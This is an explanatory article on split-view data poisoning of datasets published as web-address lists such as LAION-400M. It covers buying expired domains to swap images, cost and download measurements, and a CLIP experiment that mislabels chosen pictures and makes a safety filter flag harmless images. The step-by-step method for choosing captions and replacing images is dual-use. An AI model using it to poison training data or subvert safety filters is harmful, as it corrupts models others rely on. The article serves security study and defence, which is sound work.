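# Split-view data poisoning: when training data differs from what was annotated

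## Datasets published as lists of web addresses

Data poisoning means changing part of a training set so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Split-view data poisoning targets datasets that are published as web addresses with captions or labels, leaving each user to download the content. Months or years can pass between annotation and download, and in that time whoever controls an address can replace the content while its caption or label stays the same. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack and reported that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a popular dataset of this kind.

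### What the list holds, and why it holds no images

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-400M in 2021 for people who wanted to train models like CLIP, which learn to place an image and its caption close together in one numerical space. OpenAI, which built the first CLIP models, published them but not the 400 million image-caption pairs behind them, so outsiders needed their own pairs. Each entry in *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) contains the web address of an image but not the image itself. It also contains an identifier, a caption, the image's height and width, any Creative Commons licence, a score for how well the image and caption match, and a tag for sexual content ("not safe for work", or NSFW). A year later, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach to list 5.85 billion entries. The textbook *Principles and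 Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still names the LAION family as the most common choice for groups that replicate CLIP.

A dataset published as a list of web addresses is an address-list dataset, which Carlini and colleagues call a "distributed dataset". In everyday use, "dataset" can mean either the text file of addresses or the images themselves. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the user adamhrv complained in *Suggestion* that this leads people to mistake a licence on the file for a licence on the images. The double meaning also matters for security, because maintainers publish the file but models train on the images.

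The most obvious reason for leaving the images out is their size. The images linked from LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and the dataset's datasheet, a standard questionnaire printed in *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, rules out archiving them for that reason. Copyright is another reason. LAION owns the metadata and licenses it freely, but the images belong to other people, and LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet".

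Publishing a list of addresses also helps protect privacy. If someone finds a photograph of themselves through the list, they can ask the site that hosts it to take it down, and later downloads of the dataset will lack it, whereas a stored copy would still contain it. But a host that can delete a picture can also replace it, and an attacker needs that same ability. The datasheet template includes a question about whether the linked content will continue to exist *and* remain constant over time. In its answer in the appendix, LAION disclaims any guarantee that the content will continue to exist and does not mention whether it will remain constant.

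### One item from crawl to download

Suppose a dog breeder's website shows a photograph of a husky. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2008, visits the page and stores information about its HTML, including the image tag. The tag contains the photograph's address and often alt-text, words the page's author supplied for browsers to show if the photograph cannot load or for screen readers to read aloud.

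LAION's software later goes through Common Crawl's files, extracts the address and the alt-text, and fetches the photograph from the breeder's site. It drops the item if the alt-text has fewer than 5 characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes. It then uses CLIP to convert the image and the text into vectors and computes their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors align and has a maximum of 1. The minimum similarity was 0.3 for LAION-400M. For LAION-5B it was 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest, and Schuhmann and colleagues report that this step removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. The husky photograph passes, so the software records the scores and discards the photograph, and LAION publishes the entry.

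Later, a user downloads the images with img2dataset, a free tool that LAION's developers wrote for this purpose. It requests each address in turn and can fetch 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine. Images enter the training set only at this point, and the one from the breeder's address is whatever that address returns that day.

In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the maintainer publishes *N* pairs (*url*, *c*), where *c* is the annotation record, and *t* is the time at which the maintainer collected the item. One item is thus (*url*, *c*, *t*). The user downloads at a later time *t*′. Write *x* for the content at *t* and *x*′ for the content at *t*′:

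- at *t*, the maintainer sees *x* and records *c*;
- at *t*′, the user receives *x*′ and trains on the pair (*x*′, *c*).

The procedure does not guarantee that *x*′ equals *x*, and split-view poisoning deliberately makes them differ. Carlini and colleagues compare this to pointers in the programming language C. Practitioners treat the list as a pointer to a constant value, but it is a constant pointer to a value that can change.

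Using a single *t* is a slight simplification, because the caption dates from Common Crawl's visit and the image from LAION's own fetch, which leaves a gap even before publication. The CLIP filter gives some protection against changes during that gap, since an image unrelated to its caption will probably score too low to be included. Img2dataset does not repeat the filter at *t*′. The published attributes listed in the LAION papers do not include *t*, so a user cannot tell from an entry how long ago it was checked.

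### Who relies on whom

The user relies on the maintainer to give everyone the same list, with accurate captions, and on the download tool to fetch the content at each address faithfully. For snapshot datasets, such as the periodic dumps of Wikipedia, a curator stores the content and hands out copies, and the user relies on the curator to catch malicious changes before doing so. Carlini and colleagues assume that all of these parties are honest. There are few of them, they have reputations to protect, and much of their software is open to inspection.

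LAION-400M draws its images from about 5.6 million domains, and the user relies on every one of them to keep returning what it returned at time *t*. Most of the domains' owners have probably never heard of the dataset or promised to keep their content unchanged.

The websites on the list may also have changed owners. A domain is the name in a web address, such as example.org. Its holder pays a registrar, a company that sells registrations, to keep the name for a fixed period. During that time the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, directs requests for the name to the holder's server. If the holder stops paying, the registration lapses. Someone else may then register the name and answer every request for the old pictures without breaking into anything, and the download tool detects nothing wrong with the address.

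### Who, or what, made the annotation

Carlini and colleagues describe the attack as a difference between what an "annotator" first saw and what later users download. For some datasets, the annotators were people, who wrote the labels in older image collections such as MS-COCO and Visual Genome. Schuhmann and colleagues describe these two datasets as high quality but note that they were limited to about 330,000 and 5 million examples, respectively, because people labeled them by hand. They consider human control intractable for datasets with billions of items.

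Most large address-list datasets use captions that software copied from the alt-text in a page's HTML. Alt-text was not written as training data, and it may be a fair description, a string of keywords to attract search engines, or hardly language at all. Random samples from LAION-5B include "Europe, Italy" and "BMW-M2-M-Performance-Dekor-Long-Beach-Blue-05". The page's author may have looked at the picture when writing the alt-text, but nobody at LAION went through the entries one by one. People inspected samples, chose the similarity cutoff for LAION-400M by eye and hand-labelled some small test sets. According to the LAION-5B appendix, the project employed no crowdworkers.

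The rest of the record consists of model-computed scores for the similarity of image and caption, the probability that the image is NSFW, and the probability that it carries a watermark. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that the classifiers make mistakes and that users should not rely on the tags to produce a safe subset.

These differences affect how much anyone should trust *c* as a description of *x*, but not whether *c* describes *x*′. If a new file appeared at the address last week, neither a label that three careful people agreed on in 2014 nor a caption scraped earlier from a shop's product page is evidence of what the new file contains. So "annotator" is harmless shorthand, provided it includes a program that processed the content once, at *t*, and saved only its annotations.

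### Checking at one time and using at another

Programmers call the general flaw "time of check to time of use". Suppose a buyer has a mechanic inspect a used car on Monday and collects the car on Friday. If the seller fits bald tyres on Wednesday, the mechanic's report won't mention them, because it accurately describes the car as it was on Monday.

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a flaw in which a program checks a resource that can then change before it is used, in a way that invalidates the check. The flaw becomes a security problem when an attacker can influence the resource between the check and the use. In one of MITRE's examples, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file. Both steps refer to the file by name, so an attacker who swaps in a link to another file after the check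 can make the program write where the user has no permission. A web address is also a name, so an attacker can change what it points to in the same way.

An attacker has much more time here than in MITRE's example, where the opening lasts only for the instant between two instructions. LAION filtered the data for LAION-5B from September 2021 to January 2022 and began distributing the list on 31 March 2022, so even the first users downloaded images at least two months after the last check. The interval keeps growing for as long as people use the list.

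MITRE advises locking a resource before checking it, so that it cannot change until after use. A maintainer cannot lock 5.6 million domains, but can keep either a copy of the data or enough information to recognise a change. Storage, copyright and privacy concerns discourage keeping a copy. A change can be recognised with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Altering a single bit of the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers record the hash of *x* at *t*, so that users can compute the hash of *x*′ and discard *x*′ if the two differ, but LAION-400M was released without hashes of its images.

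### What the attacker can and cannot do

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to cause errors only on particular inputs, such as one person's photograph. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker picks, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

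The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. In a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev said that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can cause failures. For a dataset of 400 million pairs, that is 4,000 images. Some attacks may need a higher rate, depending on the attacker's aim and the model.

The attacker whom Carlini and colleagues have in mind is relatively unskilled and short of money. This person can change the content at a small subset of the addresses, at some moment after *t* and before *t*′, and has no inside knowledge beyond the published list. They cannot alter a caption, and cannot add an address to the list or remove one. The model also assumes that users do not compare what they download with a hash from the time of collection. It leaves out hacking into websites and tampering with unencrypted traffic, both of which would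 only make the attacker stronger. Since a new holder of a domain controls it for as long as the registration lasts, the attacker need not know when anyone will download. (Someone who edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled dump has minutes or hours, and has to time the edit.)

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they change the labels, the inputs or both, and puts most backdoor attacks in the last group. Split-view poisoning changes only the inputs, because the captions are fixed in the published list. However, the attacker can read the captions before choosing which addresses to take over. Someone who wants a model to connect a certain face with the word "thief" cannot add that word to the list, but can search 400 million captions for it, find which of the matching images sit on domains that are for sale, and put the face there.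 This has the same effect on training as a false label, but the attacker can only use captions that already exist for addresses they can take over.

Researchers had studied poisoning for well over a decade by then, but had mostly ignored how an attacker gets data into the training set. Carlini and colleagues describe an enormous literature in which researchers assume the attacker can modify the training set, then study the damage, whether it would be noticed, and how to defend against the attack or defeat the defences. Cinà and colleagues, for instance, begin their analysis with a victim who collects data from an untrusted source. They do cite real cases, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive language from its users in 2016. But Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so users could easily supply it with bad data. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale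 training set, and suggest that one possible reason is that nobody had worked out how to get corrupted data included. An attacker who plants a poisoned page for a crawler to find has to guess which parts of the web the next dataset will draw on. If the dataset is published as a list of addresses, the attacker can wait for the list and see which pages it includes.

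## Expired domains in image datasets

An attacker who wants to control addresses on a published list can wait for the domains behind them to lapse. For endings such as .com and .org, the registrar must remind the holder twice before the expiry date and once within five days after it. If the holder still does not pay, the registrar deletes the domain, and a grace period begins in which the holder can recover it, usually at a higher price. Anyone may register the name five days after the grace period ends, according to *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022).

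According to Infoblox, a company that monitors DNS traffic for security threats, domains can lapse when businesses fail or merge, when holders overlook renewal notices, or when employees leave without handing over responsibility for renewals. Infoblox lost one of its own domains this way, and the new owner asked for $40,000 to return it.

Suppose the dog breeder with the husky photograph retires, ignores the renewal reminders, and lets the domain expire. Some months later, a stranger registers it for the usual fee and points it to their own server. They search the LAION-400M list for the domain, find the photograph's full address and caption, and put a different picture at that address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the stranger's picture with the breeder's caption, while anyone who downloaded it earlier still has the husky.

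HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, does not prevent someone who buys an expired domain from serving different images. An HTTPS certificate shows that a server belongs to whoever controls the domain now, and a new holder can get one as easily as the old holder could. Carlini and colleagues obtained certificates for all the lapsed domains they bought.

### Trust that passes to the new owner

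Security researchers described the underlying problem years before anyone connected it to training data. In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues (2016) wrote that anyone who re-registers an expired domain inherits the "residual trust" from its earlier use. They found attackers exploiting this trust and traced many seemingly unrelated security problems to it.

So and colleagues tested how much residual trust a small budget could buy. In 2019 they registered 201 recently lapsed domains for $1,464.64, or about $7.30 each. They mainly looked for names that had received more than a million DNS lookups before expiry but had been passed over by dropcatchers, companies that register valuable names within seconds of their release. In four months the 201 domains received about 650 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. Some of the busiest had served software that was still sending them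 requests, including a code library for Android phones and a system that universities used to track how busy their computer labs were. Since bots constantly scan the whole internet, the researchers also ran servers with no domain name and used their traffic to filter out the background noise.

Img2dataset contacts old addresses in the same way, but an attacker has less to guess. So et al. needed a commercial database of past DNS lookups to guess which names would still attract requests, whereas someone attacking a dataset can count how many of the listed images each domain hosts. There may also be little competition from dropcatchers, because they look for short names, popular websites and good search rankings. A domain that only served image files to other websites might have none of these.

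### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets for the first version of their paper. Three contain photographs of faces, each labeled with the person's name. The other seven pair images with captions from web pages.

The researchers looked up every domain name in these datasets from two data centres in different places, in May 2022 and again in August. They called a domain *expired* if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN, the DNS reply for a name that does not exist. Repeating the lookups reduced the risk of mistaking a temporary fault for an expiry. An expired domain is not always available, because a holder can keep paying for a name after its DNS record has disappeared. They therefore called a domain *buyable* only if it was expired and at least one registrar listed it as for sale. They excluded names held by squatters, who register domains to resell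 them, because buying from squatters is often slow and expensive.

To work out what a given budget could buy, they ranked domains by images per dollar and started with the highest. A $10 domain with 5,000 images, for example, would come before a $50 domain with 10,000. They asked for prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, so their estimates are minimums.

The table shows eight of the thirteen datasets in the revised version of the paper, which uses prices from July 2023. The last column comes from a separate study of downloads, described below.

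| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | at least 33 |
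| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

In the text of their paper, Carlini and colleagues put the buyable share at between 0.02% and 0.79%, but the shares in their revised table run from 0.01% to 0.61%. The range in the text matches the table in the first version, which assumed a budget of $10,000 instead of $1,000, so it is probably a leftover. The table above uses the revised figures.

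Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have had time to lapse. The face collections fit this pattern well, but COYO-700M does not. It was the newest of the ten datasets, yet it had a larger share of its images on expired domains than CC3M, which was four years older. The kinds of website a dataset draws from must therefore matter as well as its age.

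A dataset with a larger exposed share can have far fewer exposed images. PubFig's 0.32% is about 190 photographs, while LAION-400M's 0.05% is about 204,000. Whether the share or the number matters more to an attacker depends on how training responds to each, which the table doesn't show.

A budget of $1,000 could not cover most of the images on expired domains. In LAION-400M, these domains hosted about 2.9 million images, roughly fourteen times the 204,000 that $1,000 could cover. The rest were on domains that no registrar offered or that cost too much for the number of images they held. A larger budget added little. In the first version of the paper, which used prices from August 2022, $10,000 bought at least 0.06% of LAION-400M. This limit matters little to an attacker who needs only a few thousand images.

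### What $60 buys

Carlini and colleagues use 0.01% as their benchmark because earlier poisoning attacks on uncurated datasets often needed no more than that. For LAION-400M, that share costs $60 a year, which works out as follows:

- 0.01% of 408 million images is 40,800 images;
- $60 divided by 40,800 is about $0.0015, or roughly 0.15 cents per image.

For COYO-700M, the same $60 would buy control of about 74,700 images, or 0.01% of the dataset, at 0.08 cents each. In PubFig, 0.01% is six photographs, so the price of controlling that share can refer to very different numbers of images depending on the dataset's size.

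Attackers can gain control of many images cheaply because they pay per domain, and some domains host thousands of images. At the average price that So and colleagues paid, $60 buys eight domains, each of which would need to host about 5,000 images from LAION-400M, but the average domain in the dataset hosts only about 73. Attackers therefore need to find a few unusually large hosts among the lapsed domains, such as an abandoned shop or photo site, which they can do by sorting the domains by images per dollar.

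The price is per year because registrars sell domains by the year. An attacker who wants to catch downloads over several years has to keep renewing the domains, and could lose them through the same kind of oversight that made them available. Even so, 40,800 images is far more than Carlini and colleagues used in their trial on a CLIP model, where replacing 1,000 images per target was often enough.

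The $60 estimate assumes that any image will do. An attacker who needs particular captions has fewer domains to choose from and may have to pay more for each useful image. However, the estimate leaves out other ways to gain control of an address, such as buying a domain from a willing owner. It also excludes domains that already had new owners by May 2022, because lookups for them worked normally and they were not counted as expired.

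### COYO-700M on the day of its release

Downloading a dataset as soon as it appears does not eliminate the risk. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M's domains on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.10% of the images, or about 747,000, for less than $1,000.

This happened because the maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the data. Suppose they fetched an image in September 2021 from a domain whose registration ended in November. The reminders, the deletion and the grace period might have lasted until early spring, and then anyone could have registered the name. The image's address would still have been on the list when the maintainers published it in August.

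If the maintainers had repeated the DNS lookups just before publication, they could have removed the domains that had lapsed by then. This would not have caught domains that lapsed later, or any that an attacker had already bought, since those would have resolved normally.

Maintainers have continued to publish lists that include expired domains. The revised paper adds three datasets published in 2023, after the first version described the attack. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains.

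### Who was still downloading

An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset only if people still download images from that domain. By 2022 many of these datasets were several years old, and researchers could have been reusing copies from earlier downloads. To find out whether anyone still requested the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of the ten datasets: the three available for purchase that hosted the most images, and three chosen at random. Starting in August 2022, they used a server to record every request to these domains.

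The server received about 15 million requests a month, or six every second. Much of this traffic had nothing to do with the datasets, because search engines and other crawlers also visit old addresses. To pick out real downloads, the researchers assumed that each download came from a single IP address, and required that address to pass two tests within some period of time:

- **Recall:** it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on the six domains, including at least one on each domain.
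- **Precision:** at least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for addresses in the dataset.

A search engine that crawls a whole site would usually fail the precision test. Someone following an old link to one picture would fail the recall test and would be very unlikely to visit six otherwise unrelated domains by chance.

For CC3M, the domains received 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 IP addresses. The precision test alone left 2,007 of these, and the recall test alone left 70. Both together left 64, which accounted for 28,000 of the monthly requests. So a few dozen machines had made more than half of the requests, and the recall test did nearly all of the filtering. (Carlini and colleagues do not explain how these 64 addresses relate to the figure of at least 29 downloads a month in their table.)

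Two other patterns suggest that these were real downloads. The published lists are in random order, yet most downloaders requested the addresses in that same order, which would be hard to explain if they didn't have the list. Also, 77% of the traffic carried the same browser label, an early-2020 version of Firefox, which img2dataset sends by default. Some downloaders finished within hours, while others took weeks.

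Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher. A download split among several machines, which is most often necessary for large datasets, would have failed the recall test at each machine's address. The researchers also noticed many downloads of smaller collections drawn from a larger list, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. These downloads would also have included poisoned images, but they did not count as downloads of the full dataset. This partly explains why the billion-image datasets appear to have so few users.

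The count does not show how many of these downloads led to a trained model, or how many of those models people used. The abstract of Carlini's 2023 talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, states that the attack could have poisoned the training data of anyone who had used LAION-400M in the previous six months. That is a little too strong, since it holds for anyone who downloaded the images during that time but not for people who trained on an older copy.

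### How the researchers avoided doing harm

Carlini and colleagues returned "404 Not Found" for every request for a dataset image and never served an altered one. The standard download tools skip an item when they receive this response. The images had already disappeared when the domains lapsed, so users lost nothing. While the researchers held the domains, nobody else could use them for an attack.

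The front page of each domain explained the study, gave a contact address and offered to return the domain to its previous owner. Nobody had contacted the researchers by the time they published. They stored visitors' IP addresses only as hashes and promised to delete the logs when the study ended. They limited their DNS lookups to 500 per second to avoid burdening the system. An ethics board at ETH Zurich classed the study as exempt from full review, and specialists at Google in security, privacy, law and ethics examined the plan.

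The researchers said they would let the domains expire again at the end of the study. Anyone could then buy them, and the addresses are still on every copy of the lists.

### Decay and downloads in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of buyable domains or the monitoring of downloads in 2025 or 2026. The available measurements are of link decay, and most come from researchers who needed the data for another purpose.

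Many more addresses have stopped working. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reported that about 10% of the links in LAION-5B were dead. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million images from DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion addresses that other researchers published in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. All of the images were available when the maintainers built the list in March 2023, but by April 2025, 21.4% of the sample failed to download.

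A dead link does not necessarily mean that its domain is for sale. Of the 2.7 million failures that Hong and colleagues recorded, 1.2 million were on domains that still served other images in the sample. The remaining 1.5 million were on domains that served none, which are more likely to be available for an attacker to buy. But the largest of those domains, which hosted 0.4% of CommonPool, had not expired. Its owner had put it behind a login screen. Across all the failures, the most common cause was a missing file, followed by sites blocking the download tool.

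In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) report that by 3 April 2026 they had tried 371.8 million addresses from DataComp and successfully downloaded 76.1%. For 10.9 million addresses, or 2.9%, the download failed because the domain name was unknown. Carlini and colleagues used the same symptom to identify expired domains, and the DataComp share is well above the 0.71% they found in LAION-400M and the 1.51% in COYO-700M. But the datasets differ, and a failure during one crawl is weaker evidence than four failed lookups over several months. Oh and colleagues also did not check whether any of the names were for sale. An attacker would need about 37,000 addresses to control 0.01% of those tried, or roughly one in 300 of those with unknown domains. The 2022 survey makes it seem likely that an attacker could get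 that many, but this is a guess because the prices haven't been checked.

Oh and colleagues wanted the images so that a model could write new, more detailed captions for them. If someone had replaced the husky with a picture of a cat before the download, the new caption would probably describe a cat, and the attacker would lose the mismatch between picture and caption. But the researchers published their captions without the images, so anyone who downloads the images later faces the same risk.

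Maintainers of text datasets also publish this way. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, released a list of 122 million documents from German academic websites, citing unsettled European copyright rules and the precedent of LAION-5B. On 3 August 2026 they tried to download samples of the documents and estimated that 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs were still available. Availability fell sharply with age, from 75% for web pages from the June 2025 crawl to 19% for those from February 2013.

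DNS failures were among the main causes here too, but an attacker could probably exploit few of them, because the crawls stayed within the domains of about 150 academic institutions. When a university shuts down a project's website, the address is usually a subdomain, such as project.university.de, which only the university can restore. An unknown name is therefore not always a lapsed registration. An image dataset with addresses from millions of small shops and blogs is much more exposed.

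People also continue to download images from old lists. The crawl by Oh and colleagues, which used img2dataset, is one example. *Theia* (2026) describes another, in which researchers collected 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of labelled web addresses. Their software checked that each file was complete and replaced any address that failed with another from the list. That works well against dead links, but the new owner of a lapsed domain can serve a complete and valid image, which such a check would accept.

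Hong and colleagues report that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets from Hugging Face 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. These were downloads of the lists of image URLs, and many users may never have fetched the images. The figures show considerable interest, but they cannot replace the 2022 monitoring, which recorded requests for the images themselves.

Lapsed domains have become a large market. Infoblox found that in the first half of 2026, people re-registered about 50,400 lapsed domains a day under generic endings such as .com and .net, nearly a fifth of all new registrations there. Many of the buyers are investors, some are security companies trying to prevent misuse of the names, and others have criminal aims. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, Infoblox estimates that one group spent more than $7 million on expired domains,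 most of which support pirated sports broadcasts. Some of these domains also control malware.

Infoblox describes a smaller case that is closer to the attack on datasets. A marketing start-up had used a domain to deliver content to other companies' websites, and the registration lapsed after a larger company bought the start-up. Major media sites still had the old addresses in their pages, and the addresses returned nothing for years, apparently without anyone noticing. In February 2026 a new owner registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

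## Training an image model on altered LAION-400M data

Controlling some of the image URLs in a dataset helps an attacker only if the images served from them change what a model learns. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing about 20,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, leaving the captions unchanged, and training one CLIP model on the altered data. The model misclassified 15 of the 20 pictures they had chosen as targets.

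### How CLIP learns from captions

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained the two together to match pictures with their captions. A batch of *N* pictures and their *N* captions has *N*² possible pairings, of which *N* are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the others.

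Write *u*ᵢ for the vector of picture *i* and *v*ⱼ for the vector of caption *j*, both scaled to length 1, and sᵢⱼ for their cosine similarity. Training minimises the loss

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right picture for caption *i*. The loss falls as both approach 1. The temperature τ, which the model adjusts during training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, where a lead of 0.1 in similarity makes one caption about four times as probable as another. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model compared each picture with 32,767 wrong captions.

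Training with this loss pulls each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch, whether or not its own caption is true. This works on ordinary web data because most captions are related to their pictures.

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training (zero-shot classification). The user writes a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of an apple", and picks the label whose text vector is closest to the picture's vector. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 1,000 classes, so to make the model classify a picture of a husky as an apple, an attacker has to move the picture's vector closer to the text vector for "apple" than to any of the other 999.

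### Finding captions instead of writing them

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) had already shown that an attacker needs very few examples to make a model mislabel a chosen picture. Carlini and Terzis picked a target picture and a wrong label, then added copies of the picture to Conceptual Captions (CC3M), each with a different caption about the label. With three of these image-caption pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time across 32 trained models. With fifteen pairs in a dataset of 15 million, it succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary tests, so a user would have had little reason to suspect poisoning.

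The captions were deliberately varied. Training can bring a picture and a caption together by moving either one's vector. If every copy of the picture had the same caption, training could move the caption's vector and leave the picture's where it was. When the captions share little except the word "basketball", moving the picture's vector is simpler than moving the vectors of all the captions.

Carlini and Terzis got some of their captions by searching the dataset for the label and using the results unfiltered, then added new image-caption pairs with these captions. A few captions were misleading, such as a description of a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but the attack still worked. A split-view attacker cannot add pairs, but can replace the images that such captions already belong to.

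Carlini and colleagues use "apple" as their example. The attacker:

1. searches the LAION-400M list for captions containing "apple" and keeps those whose images are on cheap domains that are for sale;
2. selects 1,000 of these entries;
3. chooses one picture that the model would not normally classify as an apple, such as the husky;
4. serves that picture at all 1,000 addresses.

Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets 1,000 copies of the husky, each with a caption that mentions apples. Some captions may be about orchards or pies, and a plain word search could also turn up captions about Apple computers. But the captions mainly have the fruit in common, so training pulls the husky's vector towards that of the text "a photo of an apple".

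### Twenty targets in one model

Carlini and colleagues chose ten ImageNet labels that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images on cheap domains that were for sale. For each label, they chose one picture and substituted it for 1,000 images. The domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000, or an average of at most $100 per label and ten cents per image. This limit is much higher than the 0.15 cents per image for an attacker who doesn't care about the captions.

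They also chose ten harmless pictures that they wanted the safety filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, to flag as sexual content. The filter compares a picture's CLIP vector with the vectors of a list of unsafe concepts, and flags the picture if any similarity is above a threshold. To get suitable captions, the researchers took 1,000 entries that LAION had tagged "UNSAFE" for each harmless picture, and replaced the images in those entries with that picture. Buying the domains that had hosted the original images would also have cost less than $1,000 in total.

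The researchers made all the replacements locally, so nobody else received an altered image. They then trained a model with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. It used the ViT-B-32 image encoder, and training took 32 passes through the data on 16 A100 GPUs, in batches of 3,072 pairs. The model gave six of the first ten pictures the label the researchers wanted, and the filter flagged nine of the second ten. (The main text gives the second result as "above 90%", which for ten pictures would mean all ten, but the appendix gives 90%.)

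The second goal may be easier because the filter flags any picture whose score crosses a threshold, whereas a wrong ImageNet label has to score higher than 999 others, including any that describe the picture correctly.

Poisoning one label meant replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's 408 million images, or about 0.00025%, the figure in the main text. The appendix misprints this rate as 0.000025%. All twenty targets shared one model, so the researchers replaced about 20,000 images in total, or 0.005% of the dataset. Nobody knows whether the other nineteen sets of replacements made any one attack easier or harder.

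Even 1,000 copies of a target picture are a small share of a dataset this size, so the picture would have appeared in only about one batch in 133. Over 32 passes, though, the model would have trained on it 32,000 times, nearly always with a different caption from the time before.

### How far one training run can take us

Carlini and colleagues trained only one model because training takes so much compute. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train a model on CC3M, and LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger. With six successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and that range doesn't include variation between training runs. Carlini and colleagues also tried only one number of replacements, so it is unclear whether 100 would have been enough, or whether 5,000 would have worked on the four pictures that the model did not misclassify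 as intended.

This makes it hard to predict how many images an attack on a larger dataset would need. The number might grow with the dataset, since the three pairs that Carlini and Terzis added to CC3M were one in a million, and 1,000 images in LAION-400M are a similar share, about 2.5 in a million. Other results suggest that the number of images can matter more than their share. When Carlini and Terzis planted backdoors with 300 images, the attack worked about as well in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000, though with 75 images it weakened once the dataset had more than a million. In later work on language models, about 250 documents were enough at several scales. For LAION-5B, an attacker would need 1,000 images per target if the number stays constant, or about 14,000 if the share does.

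The model was also small. Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to backdoor, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model's size to protect it. But the largest model they tested had only about 30 million parameters.

The attack on the safety filter could not affect the one distributed with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because that filter relied on an existing CLIP model, and changing web pages after a model is trained cannot poison it. The attack would matter to someone who built a similar filter on a newly trained model. Even then, a developer who removed all entries tagged "UNSAFE" before training would also remove all 10,000 images that the attacker had replaced for this purpose.

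Both goals concerned individual pictures chosen in advance. A backdoor would be more useful to many attackers, because the trigger can be added to any picture. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 images in CC3M, or 0.01% of the dataset, and planted a backdoor that worked half the time. Carlini and colleagues did not test a backdoor on LAION-400M.

### Deduplication and similarity filters

Carlini and colleagues do not mention cleaning the altered dataset before training, although it repeated some pictures 1,000 times each, with captions that did not fit them. Developers commonly remove duplicates and mismatched image-caption pairs, and either step might have stopped the attack.

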